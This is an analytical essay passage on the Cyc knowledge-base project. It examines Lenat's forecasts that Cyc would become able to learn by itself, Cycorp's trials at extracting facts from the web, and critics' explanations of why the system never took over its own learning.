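Seven years after the crossover was due, Cycorp still employed philosophers to type in knowledge, according to Hiltzik's profile. About 20 of its 65 staff were philosophers. One of them, Charles Klein, had answered an advertisement in a quarterly called *Jobs for Philosophers*. He spent his days typing in assertions about notions such as belief and answering the program's requests for clarification. The 1985 plan had called for a large group of "lightly trained" people by this stage.

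Public contributions might have closed some of the gap. Cycorp planned to release part of the knowledge base late that summer as OpenCyc, free for anyone to browse or build into other software. The full base was about 20 times larger, so the public part would have held roughly 70,000 assertions. Users could propose new facts and concepts, which a technical board would review.

To reach 100 million by 2007, Cycorp would have needed more than 16 million accepted additions a year. Witbrock and colleagues later found that reviewers could judge about four machine-made guesses a minute when they could skip the doubtful ones. At that rate, and if every submission were correct, the board would have needed 34 full-time reviewers. At one a minute, the rate for unfamiliar material, it would have needed 137, about twice Cycorp's whole staff.

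Volunteers who type in facts are still entering knowledge by hand, so OpenCyc could have made Cyc much larger and more useful without bringing it any closer to unattended growth. Cycorp eventually shut OpenCyc down. WIRED's figure of 15 million for the whole of Cyc, nine years after the deadline, makes a large volume of public contributions unlikely.

The most ambitious forecast was that Cyc would learn by experiment after about 2011. Experiments might let it discover things that nobody knew, whereas reading could give it only what somebody had already written. The same hope had been behind AM and EURISKO, but Cyc would also have common sense to draw on. If each result suggested further experiments that worked, the growth of its knowledge would be self-sustaining. The uses that WIRED listed in 2016 were much more ordinary. Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and the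 National Security Agency, according to a leaked document, had used it to look for terrorist threats. The use closest to research was at the Cleveland Clinic, which had tried using Cyc to explore new areas of medicine.

### Ready for work

By 2015 Lenat was describing the pump as 95 per cent primed. If Cyc then held about 15 million rules, the number WIRED reported the next March, full priming would have required slightly under 16 million, less than a sixth of the target for 2007.

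The following year he was reported as saying that Cyc was essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered the launch of Lucid, a company set up to sell applications of Cyc. Its author, Will Knight, wrote that Cyc was "finally ready to go to work". Cyc could be ready for customers without being ready to learn on its own. One of Lucid's projects was to let doctors at the Cleveland Clinic ask for patients who might suit a study, for example those with "bacteria after a pericardial window", a heart operation. Somebody had to extend the knowledge base and write a new interface for this. That suggests "done" meant that the general groundwork was complete and each new field would still need attention, though any new product might need such work.

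Forecasts put the size Cyc needed to reach the turning point, or at least the next stage, at 50 million in 1989, 10 million in 1991, 1 million in 1995, 100 million in 2001 and about 16 million in 2015. These figures rose and fell, whereas they would probably have settled down if Lenat had been able to estimate critical mass from Cyc's behaviour. In both 1995 and 2015, the required size was close to what Cyc already had. The forecast dates only moved later. The turning point was five years off in 1989 and, on the most natural reading, up to ten years off in 1995, and in 2001 learning by experiment was another ten years away. A string of misses is not surprising if Lenat's original odds of 10 to 20 per cent were about right, though the later forecasts came without odds.

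Growth rates give a rough check on whether anything changed once the pump was supposedly primed. On the published counts, Cyc grew by about 17 per cent a year between 2001 and 2016, and then by about 8 per cent a year if Liu's figure of 30 million is right for 2025. If the 2017 count replaces WIRED's 2016 count, the rates are about 20 per cent before 2017 and 3 per cent after. The counts are too uncertain to prove that growth slowed, but apart from the doubtful jump between 2016 and 2017, they show no sign of the acceleration Lenat predicted in 1989.

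### Cycorp after Lenat

Lenat died in 2023. That September, Stephen Wolfram's obituary, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023), called Cyc "a magnificent experiment". Wolfram, who has spent much of his own career building software that computes with knowledge about the world, added that he had never managed to use Cyc himself. The admission is friendly but telling, because Cyc was meant to become a common foundation for other people's programs.

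Liu was harsher and subtitled the 2025 essay an obituary for the project as well as its founder. In July 2026, Cycorp's website still carried the opening of Knight's article, including the announcement that Cyc was ready to go to work. The site doesn't show how many people Cycorp still employs, or whether Cyc has added any assertions since 2023 that nobody typed or checked.

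## How well did Cyc learn from text?

For Cyc's first ten years, its builders hardly tried to make it read. Lenat said in 1995 that they had avoided language understanding and machine learning as "free-lunch tactics" and had concentrated on entering knowledge. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a Cycorp overview by Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), describes the original plan as a series of ten-year efforts, starting with entering initial knowledge, followed by language understanding and finally automated discovery. On that timetable, work on reading would run from 1994 to 2004. Cycorp published its most detailed tests of learning from text in 2005 and 2006, when Cyc held more than three million assertions.

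### From a sentence to an assertion

Panton and colleagues printed enough of Cyc's dictionary to let us follow a short sentence, "Termites eat wood", most of the way into CycL.

The program first looks up the words in a dictionary. By 2006 the dictionary covered more than 20,000 single words, 40,000 phrases and 100,000 names, each linked to concepts in the knowledge base. A word can be linked to several concepts: "wood" might mean the material or a small forest, and the program has to keep both meanings at this stage.

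What happens next depends on how much accuracy the application needs. The quickest method only matches words with concepts, which would show that the sentence concerns termites, eating and wood, but not what eats what. A template such as "___ eat ___" gets the roles right, as long as the writer uses the expected wording. The slowest method parses the whole sentence. Cycorp adapted parsers from outside for this, and they would mark "termites" as the subject and "wood" as the object. The dictionary entry for "eat" then supplies a pattern for some event e, here in simplified notation:

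- isa(e, EatingEvent)
- performedBy(e, termites)
- consumedObject(e, wood)

General knowledge narrows the choice of meanings. A rule that animals eat materials, not stretches of land, would eliminate the meaning "small forest". Panton and colleagues give the example of a program searching for Lenat's occupation that finds "Lenat is a prime example". The program might take "prime" to mean a prime number, but it would drop that reading because Cyc's categories keep numbers and occupations apart.

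The assertion also needs a context, which Cycorp calls a microtheory. Assertions within a microtheory have to agree with each other but may contradict assertions in other microtheories, so vampires can exist in a microtheory for fiction but not in one for the real world. Finally, a person checks the assertion before it enters the main knowledge base.

Even if every step works, the three lines above describe an occasion on which some termites ate some wood, whereas the sentence is about what termites normally eat. Cyc had a relation for this, and the right assertion is hasDiet(Termite, Wood). A program can't work this out from grammar alone, because the headline "Police arrest protesters" has the same structure but reports a single event. Readers tell the two apart because they know something about termites and police. Cycorp may well have had further rules for such cases, but people would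 have had to write them.

Translating Cyc's formal statements into English is much easier than translating English into formal statements. To express hasDiet(Termite, Wood), Cyc fills in a template with the name of the animal, the word "typically", the right form of "eat" and the name of the food, which produces "Termites typically eat wood." The program starts from unambiguous concepts and needs only one acceptable way to express them. A program that reads must handle every wording people might choose, including "termites live on wood" and "wood makes up the termite's diet".

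*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes Cyc's English as "somewhat stilted but readable". Stilted sentences do little harm when the reader is a person, who can supply whatever is missing, but when Cyc reads, the program has to supply it. A demonstration in which Cyc explains its reasoning in fair English is therefore weak evidence that it could understand the same explanation written by someone else.

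### Searching the web for facts

In *Searching for Common Sense* (2005), Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues argued that Cyc finally had enough common sense to begin adding to its own knowledge base. They tested this by having it look for facts through Google.

The program first chose a question, such as who founded the militant group Palestine Islamic Jihad. It turned the question into search phrases like "PIJ founder" and looked at the words next to the phrase on each page it found. On one page these were "Bashir Musa Mohammed Nafi", which it could interpret as a person's name, so Nafi became a candidate. It then checked the candidate against the knowledge base. The sculptor Auguste Rodin would have failed this check because he died in 1917, long before the group existed. The program then wrote the candidate out as an English sentence, searched for that sentence, and dropped the candidate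 if no page contained it. A person reviewed the remaining candidates.

This is a clever way to avoid most of the difficulty of reading. The kind of answer was set in advance, so the program never had to understand a page, or even a whole sentence. But people made many of the choices. They picked 134 of Cyc's more than 12,000 relations by trial and error and wrote 233 search templates for them. The program chose the subjects with the most assertions in Cyc, on the assumption that these were the most interesting, and the people among them tended to be Cycorp's own staff.

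The trial produced 1,016 candidate facts. Cyc already contained 384 of them, and it rejected 4 because they contradicted the knowledge base, including one that put Iran north of itself. The second search removed 566 more. That left 61 new candidates, of which the reviewer judged 32 true and 29 false.

Just over half of the candidates that the second search kept were true. The reviewer also examined 53 of the candidates it had removed and found that 8 were true. If that sample was typical, the search threw away about 85 true facts and kept 32. Matuszek and colleagues reported that it had recognised 80 per cent of the true candidates, but they counted all the true ones it accepted and only those in a small sample of what it rejected. Scaling up the sample gives about 27 per cent. Their summary also lists 77 correct new facts, which seems to be a mistake, since 45 of these are false candidates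 that the search had rightly removed.

The second search improved precision from about 19 per cent to 52 per cent on the same estimate. The knowledge base contributed less than one might expect. Its check for contradictions caught only four of roughly 500 false candidates. Cyc's categories had already kept many bad answers from becoming candidates, but if three million assertions protected well against misreading, the effect should have been clearest in this check.

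Shah, Schneider and colleagues (2006), in *Automated Population of Cyc*, ran a larger trial with similar tools. They had the program look for nine kinds of fact about 413 terrorist groups already in Cyc, many of them obscure. These included when each group began and where it operated. For most kinds of fact, the program searched for set phrases, as before. It could also draw on descriptions, so that "Islamic terrorist group PKK" yielded a religion for the PKK. When there were only a few possible answers, it searched for each one. For example, to find out whether Yasser Arafat was married, it could search for "Yasser Arafat's wife" and "Yasser Arafat divorced".

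The program found 1,045 candidates, and 324 passed the automatic checks. Human reviewers accepted 156 of those, or 48 per cent. They accepted a candidate if it was a reasonable interpretation of the source page, even if the page was wrong, because the truth about obscure terrorist groups is hard to establish. The trial therefore measured how well the program interpreted its sources, and the share of true assertions could have been lower. Shah and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the automatic rejections were right, which implies that the program wrongly rejected about 94 candidates.

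Two thirds of the accepted facts were founding dates. The program got 57 per cent of those right, but only 38 per cent of the rest. Dates are easier to extract because writers nearly always phrase them in the same few ways and they are hard to mistake for anything else.

The program confused groups that shared a name, such as the National Liberation Armies of Bolivia and Colombia. Five such names accounted for 51 of the 168 wrong readings. Because of an oversight, the program also searched for things located in each group, and when it read that a suburb called Concord was "located in Ku Klux Klan country", it placed Concord inside the Klan. Cyc was supposed to prevent mistakes like this, which anyone with common sense would avoid. Cyc did reject a statement from a true-or-false quiz that Switzerland is north of Germany, because it already contained the correct position.

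Panton and colleagues also reported about 50 per cent correct, but this figure appears to come from the trials by Matuszek and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Panton and colleagues put precision across the work of this period at 50 to 70 per cent, and said the program found the information it searched for between 8 and about 20 per cent of the time. They judged this inadequate for a fully autonomous system but potentially very useful for making suggestions to a person, which seems about right.

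Shah and colleagues hoped to let the program enter some kinds of fact without review once those kinds had proved reliable. In their trial, only two kinds were free of errors, the names of groups' military wings and the names of their political wings, and these came to ten facts in total.

### Did learning make the next page easier to read?

Lenat's forecast depended on each batch of correct facts helping Cyc read text it could not read before. Neither web trial measured this effect, and there are reasons to think it would have been small.

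The program relied on its dictionary, its templates and Cyc's general knowledge to read text, and it added facts about particular things, such as that the African National Congress began in 1912. A founding date can help the program check other facts, since it rules out founders who died earlier, and another name for a group would give it another phrase to search for. But the date does not help with the grammar of an unfamiliar sentence, or with the difference between what termites eat and what police do. Matuszek and colleagues were looking for simple facts rather than common sense, despite the title of their paper, because simple facts are easy to find on the web and, they thought, should not need an expert's time.

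Panton and colleagues similarly distinguished data (facts about specific items) from knowledge (the rules of thumb that make data intelligible). They wrote that "Knowledge must be hand-crafted and entered into Cyc". If that is correct, the web tools were collecting data, and people still supplied the knowledge that reading depended on.

In a rule-learning trial, Cycorp had a program look for general rules in 1,680 assertions about projects and staff. Few of the rules it found were usable without editing. One was that if a manager asks for a certain share of somebody's time on a task in that person's main project, the person will probably be assigned to the task for that share. The rule is reasonable, but it would help a program read only a fairly narrow range of office documents. The facts also came from Cyc itself, so the trial did not connect reading with the discovery of rules.

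In practice, Cyc's builders used text to find gaps in its knowledge, then filled them by hand. Lenat and Marcus describe how staff went through random pieces of text to find places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The staff would enter the facts needed to see this, that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as that animals have heads. They would add that an animal has only one head and keeps it for life. This probably made later sentences easier for Cyc to understand.

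Cycorp's TextLearner project came closer to what the forecast required. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it as a "seedling", a small project to test whether a larger one is worth attempting. The aim, according to *The TextLearner System* (Curtis, Witbrock and colleagues), was to determine whether a program could acquire knowledge on its own by analysing text. *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System* (Curtis, Baxter and colleagues, 2009) describes a prototype that built a detailed model of a document and used the model to look for things to learn.

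Almost all of TextLearner was written in CycL, which is unusual for a language program. This matters for the forecast because a program whose methods of interpretation are themselves assertions could learn a rule from one document that changes how it reads the next. The web-search tools could not improve this way because people wrote their templates. But this possibility does not show that TextLearner's reading improved. TextLearner was a prototype meant to test feasibility, far from a knowledge base that grows unattended, and in 2023 Lenat and Marcus did not credit Cyc's growth to any system of this kind.

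### What the knowledge base was good for

Cyc was more successful at helping people than at replacing them. When somebody entered the rule that different horses don't share a leg, one tool helped them generalize it, category by category, to the rule that different physical objects don't share parts. Generalizing further would be a mistake, because different objects can share an owner or a country of origin. Another tool flagged existing assertions that seemed to contradict a new one. Often both were true in different contexts, such as different years, and the person could then separate them. Both tools used the knowledge base to help improve it, as Lenat had hoped. The results of the web searches were likewise useful as suggestions.

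Outsiders still struggled to enter complicated knowledge. Russ (2003) reported in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* that specialists using Cycorp's KRAKEN tools entered only about five to seven rules each during an evaluation. Russ proposed that they instead write examples, which are easier, and let the program work out the rules.

Cycorp also gave Cyc a way to get facts without reading text. Much of the world's factual information is already in databases, and a person can describe in CycL what each column means, for instance that it holds someone's office telephone number. Cyc can then translate a question into database queries and combine the answers with its own rules. The facts stay in the database, where other people keep them up to date. Panton and colleagues give the example of share prices, since a copy stored in Cyc would be out of date almost at once.

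The Cleveland Clinic's system for finding patients for studies shows the appeal of this approach. A doctor's request is short and comes from a narrow field, and the doctor can rephrase it if the results are wrong. Cyc's knowledge of how operations, infections and dates relate is useful here. The system had to interpret questions well enough to search records, which is easier than learning medicine from journals.

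Lenat and Marcus describe another project with the clinic, for the US National Library of Medicine, that was closer to research. It used databases linking patients' genomes to their diseases. Statistical analysis of such data finds large numbers of correlations between mutations and diseases, many of them accidental. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that would explain each correlation. For example, a mutation might lie next to a gene whose protein affects a chemical reaction, which might lead, some ten steps later, to weak bones at an early age. Such a chain usually implied something else that researchers could check in the patient records, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D.

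This is a good use for a large store of rules, and the patient records provided an independent check on Cyc's explanations. Lenat and Marcus give no figures for how many of the explanations held up. Cyc reasoned about correlations that a statistical program had found and did not have to learn from text, so the outcome is better evidence about the value of its inference than about its ability to read.

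### Language models as translators

Cycorp continued to present the knowledge base as the work of people. Its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes experts "painstakingly identifying" tens of millions of rules. In July 2023, shortly before he died, Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that games and language understanding had sped up the work, but that somebody still checked each axiom by hand. The checker decided whether it was usually true, whether it was general enough and which contexts it belonged in.

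This is hard to take quite literally, since the project's total labour allows only about eight minutes for each of 30 million assertions. Still, Lenat did not announce that Cyc was now learning by itself, though he had good reason to if he thought it was.

He and Marcus also conceded that Cyc often didn't understand English well enough. They proposed getting help from large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Cycorp's staff had asked one, OpenAI's GPT-3, to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain date in September 2022. The answer amazed them at first because it had the right general shape, with a blue object, a location in Paris and a date split into day, month and year. When they looked more closely, they saw that the date was touching the blue object, the "you"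 was missing, and several of the relations had the wrong names or the wrong number of slots.

Lenat and Marcus thought a flawed translation like this might be a better starting point for Cyc than plain English. The language model would produce a draft, and Cyc would repair it as automatically as possible. Before adding the result, Cyc would test whether it could already prove or disprove it. One example isn't enough to tell how often the repairs would succeed. Cyc could reject a draft in which a date touches something, because dates aren't the kind of thing that can touch. It would have more trouble with a draft that was well formed and sensible but meant something different from the original sentence.

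They also proposed improving the drafts by using Cyc's strength at producing English. Cyc could turn assertions it already held into English sentences, and the language model would try to translate them back. Since the original assertion was the correct answer, Cyc could correct each mistake without a person having to write the translation, so this could generate a very large number of practice examples with little effort. The drawback is that the model would be practising on Cyc's own English, in which termites "typically eat wood", while most writers leave out the "typically".

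## Why did Cyc never take over its own learning?

In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed that language models should translate English into CycL, implying that Cyc's main problem was now language. For most of his career, Lenat had said that programs stop learning because they know too little. His critics blamed Cyc's logical language, its lack of a general learning method, or the lack of anything outside the program to correct its mistakes. More than one of these explanations may be true, but each suggests a different fix.

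| Explanation | What should have helped | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc knew too little | More common-sense assertions | Reading stays as poor after a large increase |
| Reading already requires understanding | Someone or something else to choose the right meanings | A program starts with no understanding and learns from text anyway |
| Logic is the wrong form for such knowledge | A different representation | Cyc learns well from accurate translations into CycL |
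| Cyc lacked a general method of learning | A method that improves Cyc's own reading | New facts alone make Cyc a better reader |
| Cyc had no source of corrections | Automatic checks against something outside Cyc | Errors continue at the same rate despite such checks |

### Did Cyc know too little?

Lenat wrote in 1989, "The more you know, the more (and faster) you can learn." He estimated that EURISKO contained about ten thousand pieces of knowledge, while a six-year-old had about a billion. On this view, EURISKO stalled because it had too little knowledge to keep learning.

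The best evidence for this came from expert systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued that each new piece of knowledge improves a program more than the last, until the program reaches the level of a competent practitioner. Many narrow tasks needed only 50 to 1,000 rules to reach that level. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had helped to build Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814, and rules for interpreting a mass spectrum cut it to 1,284,792. Basic chemistry reduced the number to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, another laboratory measurement, reduced it to one.

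The first four stages gave little reason to expect the result of the fifth. If common sense works the same way, a knowledge base could read badly for decades and then suddenly read well. But the resonance rules are useful only with measurements of the sample, so the fifth stage added new evidence as well as new knowledge. Dendral also started from a complete list of possible answers, which a program reading a newspaper doesn't have. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less hard evidence for the value of broad knowledge than for the value of specialised knowledge, which is why they called the first claim a hypothesis and the second a principle.

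Cyc's developers guessed that writers take for granted perhaps a few million things about the world. Cyc already held about that many assertions at the time of Cycorp's web trials, but only about half of the facts it proposed were right. By 2023 it held tens of millions, and people were still checking every axiom. Lenat no longer claimed that Cyc was short of common sense. He told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that most of what remained to add was specialized knowledge in fields such as finance or oncology.

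One of Lenat's earlier estimates would support the explanation that Cyc has never been large enough to learn on its own. In their 1989 book on Cyc, Lenat and Guha estimated that they had entered 0.1 per cent of common sense and that Cyc would need 10 to 50 per cent. Ten per cent would be 50 million entries or 100 million assertions, depending on whether we start from half a million entries or a million assertions. If that estimate is right, we can't infer from Cyc's failure to learn what a larger version would do. But Lenat must have abandoned the estimate if he thought the pump was 95 per cent primed at about 15 million.

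The totals also exaggerate how much common sense Cyc gained. Its terrorism database alone held more than 200,000 assertions, such as the year a group was founded, and another million of these would hardly help a program understand a novel. Cyc's general knowledge was still useful. According to Lenat, the Cleveland Clinic's system for finding patients needed about 120,000 new assertions, but 95 per cent of the assertions it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. This is good evidence that common sense carries over from one field to another in reasoning, but weaker evidence about Cyc's ability to read, because the doctors chose their intended meaning from interpretations that Cyc suggested.

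Liu found a possible sign in the accounts that Cyc had begun to help with its own learning. Adding an assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. Liu doubted that this showed much, since rules that a business has already written down are easier to formalise than common sense, and costs fall with practice in most industries. The drop is also calculated from assertion counts, and what those counts measured probably changed around 2017.

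Cycorp could have tested the explanation by removing a random half of Cyc's general assertions and measuring how much worse it became at reading. If it read almost as well without them, adding more assertions of the same kind would probably have helped little. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. The record is strong evidence that a few million assertions were not enough, but without such an evaluation it can't rule out a threshold in the hundreds of millions.

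### The circle between reading and understanding

Lenat and Feigenbaum's own examples are good evidence that reading was the wrong source of common sense. To rule out a flying statue in "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", a reader must already know about statues and air travel. They also quoted a newspaper report in which the oil company Texaco "lost" a "battle" and the Supreme Court "dismantled" its protection, "pushing" it to the "brink" of bankruptcy. A program that took these words literally would add false statements to its knowledge base.

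Even a small metaphor in a program's representation of knowledge can lead it to a false conclusion. One early language program represented falling as gravity carrying something downwards. It also had a rule that anyone who fell into a river would drown if they couldn't swim and had no friends nearby to help. When someone fell into a river, the program concluded that gravity had drowned, because gravity had no limbs to swim with and no friends to help it.

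If a program has to understand the world in order to read, it can't get that understanding by reading. But sentences vary in difficulty, so a program that can read only "Surgeons are doctors" might use what it learns to read something slightly harder, and so on. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that researchers had, in a sense, already solved language understanding, and that their programs now needed only more information about the world. They added that each new page would require more of this information.

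The evidence on how much Cyc could learn by reading is confusing. Guha and Lenat claimed in *Enabling Agents to Work Together* (1994) that Cyc could correctly parse about 75 per cent of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of USA Today. When Cyc knew all the names in one of these sentences, they wrote, it could usually translate the sentence into CycL about as well as the staff did. If they were right, Cyc already had plenty of text it could read in 1994. Yet the web tools of 2005 avoided parsing whole pages, and people still had to review what the tools found.

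The 1994 claim may have been too generous. Or Cyc may have been able to read many sentences without becoming a better reader, because news stories report events and leave out the common sense needed to understand them. This suggests a narrower version of the circularity argument, in which reading depends on common sense but text supplies facts such as founding dates instead. Unlike the claim that Cyc simply knew too little, this version implies that people would have to type in more common sense, because more reading of the same kind would not supply it, even with a perfect translator.

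### Was logic the wrong form?

A person can agree that an intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge and still object to CycL. Wolfram agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat about the need for knowledge, but treated how to encode and use it as separate questions.

Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted most knowledge written down as explicit statements because a program can examine such a statement, check it against others, correct it, or use it in an analogy. This is much harder with knowledge built into a procedure.

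The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1991) answered them in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He rejected their focus on explicit statements. He argued that what a representation means depends on how a system uses it and in what situation, and that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it represents. For example, a note on a kitchen table might read "Back at four". Anyone who lives in the house knows who wrote it, which day it refers to and whether it means the afternoon. Very little of this is in the words, and people understand the note because of where it is and how they use it.

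Lenat responded by writing down the situation as well. Cyc's microtheories allow "Ronald Reagan is president" to be true of the United States in 1985 and false in 1995. A 1998 Cycorp report listed twelve dimensions of context, including time, place, culture and topic. Lenat dismissed the idea that a program needs a body, calling it "mystical worship of physical embodiment".

This deals with part of Smith's objection. Cyc's builders could represent when the note was written and who wrote it, once they realised that these mattered. They did not answer Smith's deeper claim, that a representation gets its meaning from use. They also gave a reading program another difficult job, working out where each assertion belonged. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, in *Usability of Upper Level Ontologies* (2010), examined the version of Cyc that the company had released to researchers. Some of its contexts lay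 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and a trained specialist could easily take several minutes to choose the right one. If an expert needs that long to file a fact, a program will have many chances to file it wrongly.

In 1993 the journal Artificial Intelligence published reviews of Lenat and Guha's book by critics including Drew McDermott and John Sowa. By then the team had replaced much of the language the book described, so the reviews were partly about a system that no longer existed. In their reply, *Re: CycLing Paper Reviews*, Guha and Lenat said that Cyc's most promising short-term uses were "relatively 'mundane'" ones, such as making spreadsheets smarter and giving people better access to data in different databases. This was a good forecast, and it suggests that CycL suited some kinds of work quite well. Databases, unlike English paragraphs, already consist of explicit facts in fixed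 categories.

Liu went further and suspected that much of what English sentences convey can't be put into a language like CycL at all. He searched Cycorp's publications and found only four English sentences translated into CycL. They included "Bill Clinton sleeps" and "An AI researcher is a kind of computer scientist", and none contained irony, idiom or a troublesome metaphor. Liu also pointed to ABBYY, a software company that spent over $80 million on a machine translation system built around a universal language of concepts. By the early 2010s ABBYY had realised it couldn't compete with Google's statistical translation, and it turned its knowledge base to other uses.

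The four published examples are weak evidence, because Cycorp was secretive and may have had harder ones. ABBYY met similar trouble, but a method can fail commercially and still be possible. We can be more confident that translating into CycL was slow even for people, though the language accounts for only part of Lenat's 80 minutes per rule. If CycL was the main obstacle, a faster reader would have run into the same questions that slowed the staff.

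### Content or a method of learning?

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed the "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", which states that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, still undiscovered method of reasoning. They thought researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that the bottleneck was knowledge. In any case, they considered methods of reasoning a kind of knowledge, which people could add along with the rest.

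Cycorp turned off Cyc's general reasoning engine in 2010 because it was so slow that the system ran faster without it. By 2007, Cyc had 1,097 specialised reasoning modules and five more that chose which of them to use. When Cyc ran out of time on a problem, the staff asked a human expert how to solve it, then added the answer to Cyc as new assertions and sometimes as a new module. The hypothesis can hardly be wrong if "knowledge" covers any program that somebody finds it necessary to write, including these modules. Lenat could defend it that way, but it would then be less useful to a forecaster, since reading an encyclopedia would give Cyc facts but not new reasoning modules.

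The economist Robin Hanson defended Lenat's emphasis on content in *I Heart CYC*, a December 2008 blog post. He had been debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, about whether a machine could rapidly improve itself. Yudkowsky had praised EURISKO, so Hanson replied that anyone who admired the program should consider what Lenat, its inventor, had learned from it. Lenat had concluded that architecture, the general design of a system, matters less than people think, and that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson granted that many of Cyc's design choices were debatable, but he thought any project of its size would attract such complaints. He expected that if knowledge was as important as Lenat believed, serious attempts at AI would import what Cyc had collected, whatever form they stored it in.

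Yudkowsky replied in the comments that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He suggested replacing the English names in the program with meaningless ones and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. He thought little would remain of Cyc except some logic and arithmetic, because a symbol called "Horse" has no connection with horses apart from the name a programmer gave it. McDermott had recommended much the same exercise in 1976, to break researchers' habit of giving parts of their programs flattering names like UNDERSTAND.

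Lenat and his colleagues had used the same argument against expert systems in 1985, and their remedy was to connect each symbol to many others. Yudkowsky objected that a large network of meaningless symbols is still meaningless. This seems too strong. If someone consistently renamed every concept in Cyc, it would draw the same inferences, and the doctors in Cleveland could use them once somebody translated the names back. Those inferences would be useful because the structure of Cyc's symbols matches something in the world, though Cyc itself could not easily check whether the match was right.

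Yudkowsky had made a better argument a year earlier in *Truly Part of You* (2007). He recommended asking how you would regenerate a piece of knowledge if someone deleted it from your mind. A student who understands geometry may be able to prove Pythagoras' theorem again after forgetting it, but one who only memorised it can't. A system that can regenerate its knowledge can also add to it, because whatever produced that knowledge can produce more.

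Cyc passes this test for its inferences, such as the conclusion that Socrates is mortal. But if someone deletes the rule that horses have heads, and no more general rule implies it, a person has to type it in again. People can't work out most of what they know just by thinking either, such as the capital of Mongolia, but they can look it up, and they could learn that horses have heads from a single horse. Lenat wanted Cyc to have this ability too. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether enough content would produce it, and as far as anyone has shown, it didn't. Cycorp's TextLearner might in principle have learned to read better, but the company reported no run in which it did.

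### Nothing to correct the mistakes

Expert systems improved because experts kept correcting them. Lenat and Feigenbaum explained that specialists cannot list all their rules in advance, so engineers build a rough version and the specialists point out its mistakes. These corrections supply most of the missing rules. EURISKO got similar feedback from its war game, where simulated battles showed whether a fleet was any good.

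A program that reads about the world in general has no opponent to expose its mistakes. Clive Thompson's 2001 article described how Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. Somebody had entered that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but nobody had entered that a statue has to keep its shape. Cyc also inferred at one stage that everybody was a friend of Lenat's, since this was true of the people in its knowledge base. Both conclusions were consistent with its assertions, and people noticed the mistakes because they knew about statues and Lenat.

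In 1989 Lenat considered another route, which he called the "100% Natural Approach". Researchers would work out what evolution has built into human infants, give a machine the same equipment and a suitable body, and let it play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. Physical contact with its surroundings would correct the machine's mistakes. Lenat chose instead to enter the initial knowledge by hand, and left Cyc's experiments until after it had read what people already knew. If learning common sense requires corrections from the world, the experiments should have come earlier.

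Learning may not require direct experience. People learn about Napoleon without meeting him, mostly by trusting their sources and noticing when something doesn't fit. Cyc could do some of this, but its check for contradictions had caught very few of the false candidates in the first web trial. Cycorp also tried to get corrections from the public through FACTory, an online game in which players marked Cyc's statements as true, false or meaningless. Lenat said that some played for 50 hours a month. The game would have helped with precision, but only by adding thousands of unpaid people to those already checking.

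To test how much the lack of corrections mattered, someone would have to give the same version of Cyc automatic access to reliable answers in one field, then ask it new questions in that field. If it made fewer mistakes, that would support the idea that a lack of corrections had held it back. But Cyc could benefit only if it could change its methods in response, as well as its facts. This makes the lack of corrections hard to separate from the lack of a learning method, and I doubt that corrections or a learning method would have helped Cyc much without the other.

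### Liu's objection to neural translators

Lenat's last proposal seemed to Liu to come close to contradicting his life's work. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. CycL can express the meaning of ordinary sentences in any language, so one could translate Japanese into English by going through CycL.
2. Translation requires common sense, for example to decide what "they" refers to.
3. Turning CycL into English requires almost none, because Cyc could already do it with templates.
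4. The common sense must therefore go into the step from Japanese to CycL.
5. Lenat held that neural networks trained from scratch can't have common sense, so they should fail at this step.
6. Yet he and Marcus wanted such networks to translate into CycL.

Liu is wrong to treat translation into CycL and translation between human languages as needing exactly the same amount of common sense. A translator can often leave an ambiguity unresolved. If the other language also has a word that could refer to either the police or the demonstrators, the translator can use it without deciding, whereas translating into CycL requires choosing one. This makes translation into CycL harder than ordinary translation, so correcting the mistake strengthens the argument.

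Lenat and Marcus expected Cyc to repair the networks' drafts, so they could consistently say that Cyc supplied the common sense. That holds for absurd drafts, like the one in which a date touched a blue object. But when a draft is sensible but wrong, Cyc has to detect that another reading is more plausible. It would hardly need the translator if it could do that reliably from the English, and if it has to accept the network's choice, then the network is supplying the common sense. This is not a strict contradiction, but the more the arrangement succeeds without repairs, the weaker Lenat's older claim becomes.

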